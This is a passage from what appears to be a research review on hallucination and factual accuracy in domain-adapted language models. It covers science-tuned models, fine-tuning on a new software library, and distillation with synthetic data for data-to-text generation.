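| Certainty of wording, from 1 to 6 | 4.84 | 4.87 | 0.15 |
| Typical token probability | 88% | 86% | 0.36 |
| Valid citations (CiteVal) | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0.22 |

The science models' claims had less support and were worded slightly more assertively. These models also had lower internal confidence and gave fewer valid citations. The effect size is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call values around 0.2 small. With 2,500 prompts per model, even tiny differences are statistically significant.

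Results for the seven pairs are less uniform. Support in the reference text fell in five pairs and stayed the same in the two SciTulu pairs. The science model sounded more assertive in four pairs and had lower internal confidence in four, but only two pairs showed both changes. In the three largest pairs, with 14, 32 and 70 billion weights, the science model had higher internal confidence. The finding that science models sound more assertive despite lower internal confidence therefore describes the group averages better than most of the individual pairs.

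Some of the differences in VeriScore may reflect length. Like CiteVal, VeriScore combines precision with a target for recall, here 19 supported claims. If a paragraph has n claims and a share p of them are supported, its score is roughly

2pn / (n + 19)

SciLitLLM1.5-7B averaged 14.4 claims and its general counterpart 17.1. Their mean scores of 0.549 and 0.594 imply that about 64% and 63% of their claims had support, so the science model may have made fewer claims without being less accurate. OpenScholar, a science model that retrieves papers before answering, had a higher VeriScore than its general counterpart, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute to retrieval. But it also made more claims, and the same calculation implies that 62–63% of claims had support for both models. These estimates are rough because they use averages instead of individual paragraphs.

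The automatic scores also agreed poorly with people. Annotators with degrees in each field judged 958 claims. Cohen's kappa between their judgements and the automatic ones was 0.27 for VeriScore and 0.05, barely above chance, for OpenFActScore. VeriScore's figure may be too high because the annotators worked mainly from the same search results it used. OpenFActScore showed the most consistent drop in support but agreed least with the annotators. It counts a true claim as unsupported if the reference text doesn't mention it.

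The evidence on citations is firmer, because CiteVal scores fell in all seven pairs. Part of the drop comes from shorter reference lists. SciTulu-70B averaged 2.1 citations per response, compared with 5.1 for its counterpart. But SciLitLLM1.5-14B gave nearly as many as its counterpart (5.5 and 5.7) and still scored lower (0.278 and 0.323). These models still invented references despite having more scientific training data.

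### Coverage, format or forgetting

The type of added data may matter more than the amount. The S1-Base models received further pretraining on 170 million scientific papers, and the SciLitLLM models on textbooks and journal articles containing nearly 13 billion tokens. OpenFActScore fell by 0.05 to 0.07 in all four of these pairs. SciTulu and OpenScholar were only fine-tuned on instructions and responses, and their scores changed by 0.02 or less. The families differ in other ways, so this pattern is only suggestive. SciFactCheck may also be a poor match for some of the training, since part of the instruction data teaches models to work with scientific texts that the user supplies.

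Abu Ahmad and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline, including forgetting, interference between new and stored facts, and errors in the scientific corpora. They didn't test these explanations. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026) provides a more direct test, with two model families fine-tuned on four domain corpora and evaluated on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.6 points, and only 9 of 96 combinations of model and task improved. The results fit none of four simple explanations:

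- Format: fine-tuning makes a model expect chat-style prompts, so a test in plain text puts it at a disadvantage. But the 1.6-point drop remained when each model had the format that suited it best.
- General forgetting: this should do the most damage to general knowledge. Accuracy fell by 0.98 points on MMLU, the general test, and by 1.93 points on the domain tests.
- Overfitting: the damage should have varied with the size of the training set as overfitting predicts, but the correlation was −0.27, in the wrong direction.
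- Unstable training: the typical difference between runs was 0.46 points, much smaller than the drop.

The larger drop in multiple-choice accuracy on domain questions would fit interference, because new facts should most resemble stored facts from the same domain. But the drop can't establish that interference caused it.

Raw text may be an especially poor choice for fine-tuning a model to answer questions. *Domain Adaptation of Large Language Models for Polymer-Composite Additive Manufacturing* (2026) reports 5.6% accuracy after fine-tuning on unstructured technical documents, compared with 94.4% for the untuned model. The relevance figures were 32.5% and 67.5%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so these may be shares of head-to-head comparisons rather than separate scores. Either way, the untuned model did much better, and the fine-tuned one often failed to address the question.

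Retrieval uses domain text without training on it. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, answers written using the corpus were shorter than answers from memory and scored higher. When given passages from the wrong domain, four of six models stopped answering, and their scores fell to between 0 and 0.07. The other two kept answering but scored no better than they had from memory.

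### Learning a new software library

Question-and-answer pairs are closer to what users want than raw documents, but a model can learn the answers without learning the subject. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with QLoRA on 1,260 pairs about Lamini, a software library that was probably too new to appear in the pretraining data.

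On test questions, GPT-4 judged 44% of the answers correct, 38% correct with extra details, and 18% wrong. The answers averaged 86 words and the references 48. In one answer, the model correctly wrote that users can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data, then added general remarks about the cost of fine-tuning. Those remarks are closer to irrelevant than invented, but nobody checked whether the extra details were true across the whole test.

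Most test questions closely resembled training questions, so these results mainly measure recall of trained answers. The researchers also made 38 harder questions by combining pairs of test questions, and 24% of the model's answers to these were wrong. One question was whether Lamini, which works mainly with text, could handle audio and video. The model's answer was yes, but the reference answer was that this might require other tools.

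The model did much worse when the researchers tested whether it knew the library's functions. They chose 39 names of functions and settings, and applied four tests in order, dropping each name once it failed:

| Test | Names with an obvious meaning (23) | Other names (16) |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 | 3 |
| Name the function that does a given task | 9 | 0 |
| Choose it from five similar names | 1 | 0 |
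| Compare it with a function in another library | 0 | 0 |

A model with no training on Lamini can describe "cancel_job" but not "test_cache". The third test is the most informative because the wrong options also sounded plausible. The model chose correctly for one name out of nine, while random guessing would get about two right. It had apparently learned what kind of name to expect, which resembles the substitution of familiar function names described earlier. The final test involved only one function, so its result means little.

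Porwal and colleagues didn't run these tests on the model before fine-tuning, so they can't show how much it learned. They also inferred that the material was new to the model because the library was recent and its vocabulary unusual. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes a better check, which is to question the base models first. Before fine-tuning, six models correctly answered only 3.8% to 6.0% of questions about the new facts.

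The added pairs helped with questions much like those in training, but helped less when the model had to use facts in a new way. The training set was very small, so more pairs, or several differently worded pairs about each function, might have worked better.

### Synthetic text for domains without examples

The results are more encouraging when the model has to describe data in its input. Kasner and Dušek's 2024 benchmark, QUINTD-1, contains structured data from five domains but no reference texts. In their tests of open models with 7 billion weights, 76% to 86% of the generated texts contained at least one error.

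Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, compared three ways to use a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on this benchmark. The first was zero-shot use, which means prompting the model without examples. The second was fine-tuning on about 40,000 WebNLG pairs, which come from other domains. The third was distillation from a larger "teacher" model:

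1. The researchers took 100 real inputs from the target domain, such as phone specifications, with no accompanying text.
2. The teacher, a 32-billion-weight model fine-tuned on WebNLG, wrote a text for each input.
3. The small model trained on these pairs of real inputs and synthetic texts.

In some versions, they collected 500 real inputs per domain or made altered copies of the original 100. GPT-5.1 then looked for errors in texts about 100 new inputs from each domain. The table gives the percentage of texts with at least one error:

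| Domain | Zero-shot | WebNLG only | Distilled, 100 real inputs | Distilled, 500 real inputs | Distilled, 100 real inputs and altered copies | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 46 | 26 | 21 | 19 | 10 | 8 |
| Ice hockey games | 73 | 75 | 21 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Weather forecasts | 99 | 96 | 92 | 76 | 69 | 69 |
| Phone specifications | 71 | 80 | 58 | 50 | 51 | 36 |
| National statistics | 87 | 77 | 47 | 42 | 28 | 22 |
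| Average | 75 | 71 | 48 | 38 | 32 | 27 |

Fine-tuning on other domains helped the small model most on Wikidata facts, which closely resemble WebNLG inputs. On weather forecasts, its average number of errors per text rose from 6.1 to 16.7, partly because the texts became about six times as long. The 32-billion-parameter model gained far more from the same training pairs. Its error rate fell from 47% to 2% on hockey games and from 61% to 22% on national statistics.

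Fine-tuning on inputs from the target domain made a much bigger difference to the small model, and it reduced invention by a larger proportion than misreadings of the data. Averaged over the five domains, statements that the input could neither support nor refute fell from 0.53 per text in zero-shot use to 0.05 with altered copies, while statements that contradicted the input fell from 1.54 to 0.90.

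The measured error rates depend on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro found errors in 58% of the distilled model's texts about national statistics, more than twice as many as GPT-5.1, but it also found errors in 96% of the zero-shot texts. Three of the researchers checked texts for 60 inputs and, in every domain, found fewer errors in the distilled model's texts than in the zero-shot texts. They knew the project well and had chosen the inputs to include different kinds of error, so their check is better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for the error rates.

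Song and colleagues had both judges rate how much of the important content each text covered, to check whether the distilled models were just leaving facts out. Averaged over the domains, the distilled models covered more than the zero-shot and WebNLG versions of the same size, and nearly as much as the best teachers. Omission therefore doesn't explain the overall improvement, but it could still contribute in a single domain such as hockey, where the average text length fell from 63 tokens to 38.

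The teacher limits what distillation can achieve. For weather forecasts, 69% of the teacher's texts contained errors, and the small model did no better. For phones, a teacher without WebNLG fine-tuning produced a better small model, with an error rate of 38% instead of 51%. Song and colleagues suggest that pretraining had already given the teacher a lot of information about phones and that WebNLG fine-tuning made it less able to use that information.

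### Volume and variety

The altered copies came from two methods. The first kept only part of each input. A hockey record has eight blocks of information, such as the teams and the score, so there are 255 ways to keep at least one block, and the 100 records yielded 25,500 inputs. The second swapped values between records or, for national statistics, changed some of the numbers. These changes may encourage a model to copy from its input, because it can't rely on the usual combinations of values.

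On average, the altered copies reduced errors more than collecting five times as many real inputs did. The difference is modest (32% compared with 38%), and with 100 test inputs per domain, a gap under about 10 points could be due to chance. The real inputs did slightly better on phones and led to fewer errors per weather forecast (2.8 compared with 4.5).

This comparison doesn't separate variety from volume, because the sets with altered copies contained between 2,000 and 65,000 training pairs per domain, while the larger real sets contained 500. But volume alone doesn't predict the gains. The largest gain over the 500 real inputs was for national statistics, where the set with altered copies was only four times as large.

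The larger real sets and the altered copies added different kinds of variety. The real sets had more varied content, with 1,762 different values for Wikidata compared with 416 in the original inputs. The altered copies mostly rearranged existing content into new and often shorter inputs. Song and colleagues think the copies helped because a teacher can describe a short input more accurately, which gives the small model better examples. If so, the gain came partly from cleaner training text. The best kind of alteration varied by domain. For weather forecasts, partial inputs alone led to 2.0 errors per text and inputs with exchanged values led to 4.9. For national statistics, partial inputs led to 1.5 and inputs with changed numbers led to 0.45.

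Another experiment in the same study compared training data from outside the target domains. The researchers fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on one of three datasets: WebNLG; E2E, with 46,733 pairs, all about restaurants; or a filtered part of KELM, with 18,723 automatically written texts. The restaurant data was the largest set but gave worse results overall than the more varied WebNLG data. On hockey games, the model trained on restaurant data made no errors, compared with 0.02 per text after training on WebNLG, but it did so by leaving out more of the game, and its coverage score was 2.6 out of 5 instead of 4.0. On weather forecasts, it made about twice as many errors as the WebNLG model and also covered less. The KELM texts led to the most errors in every domain. They cover far more subjects than the restaurant data, but this variety did not make up for how often the texts failed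 to match their input.
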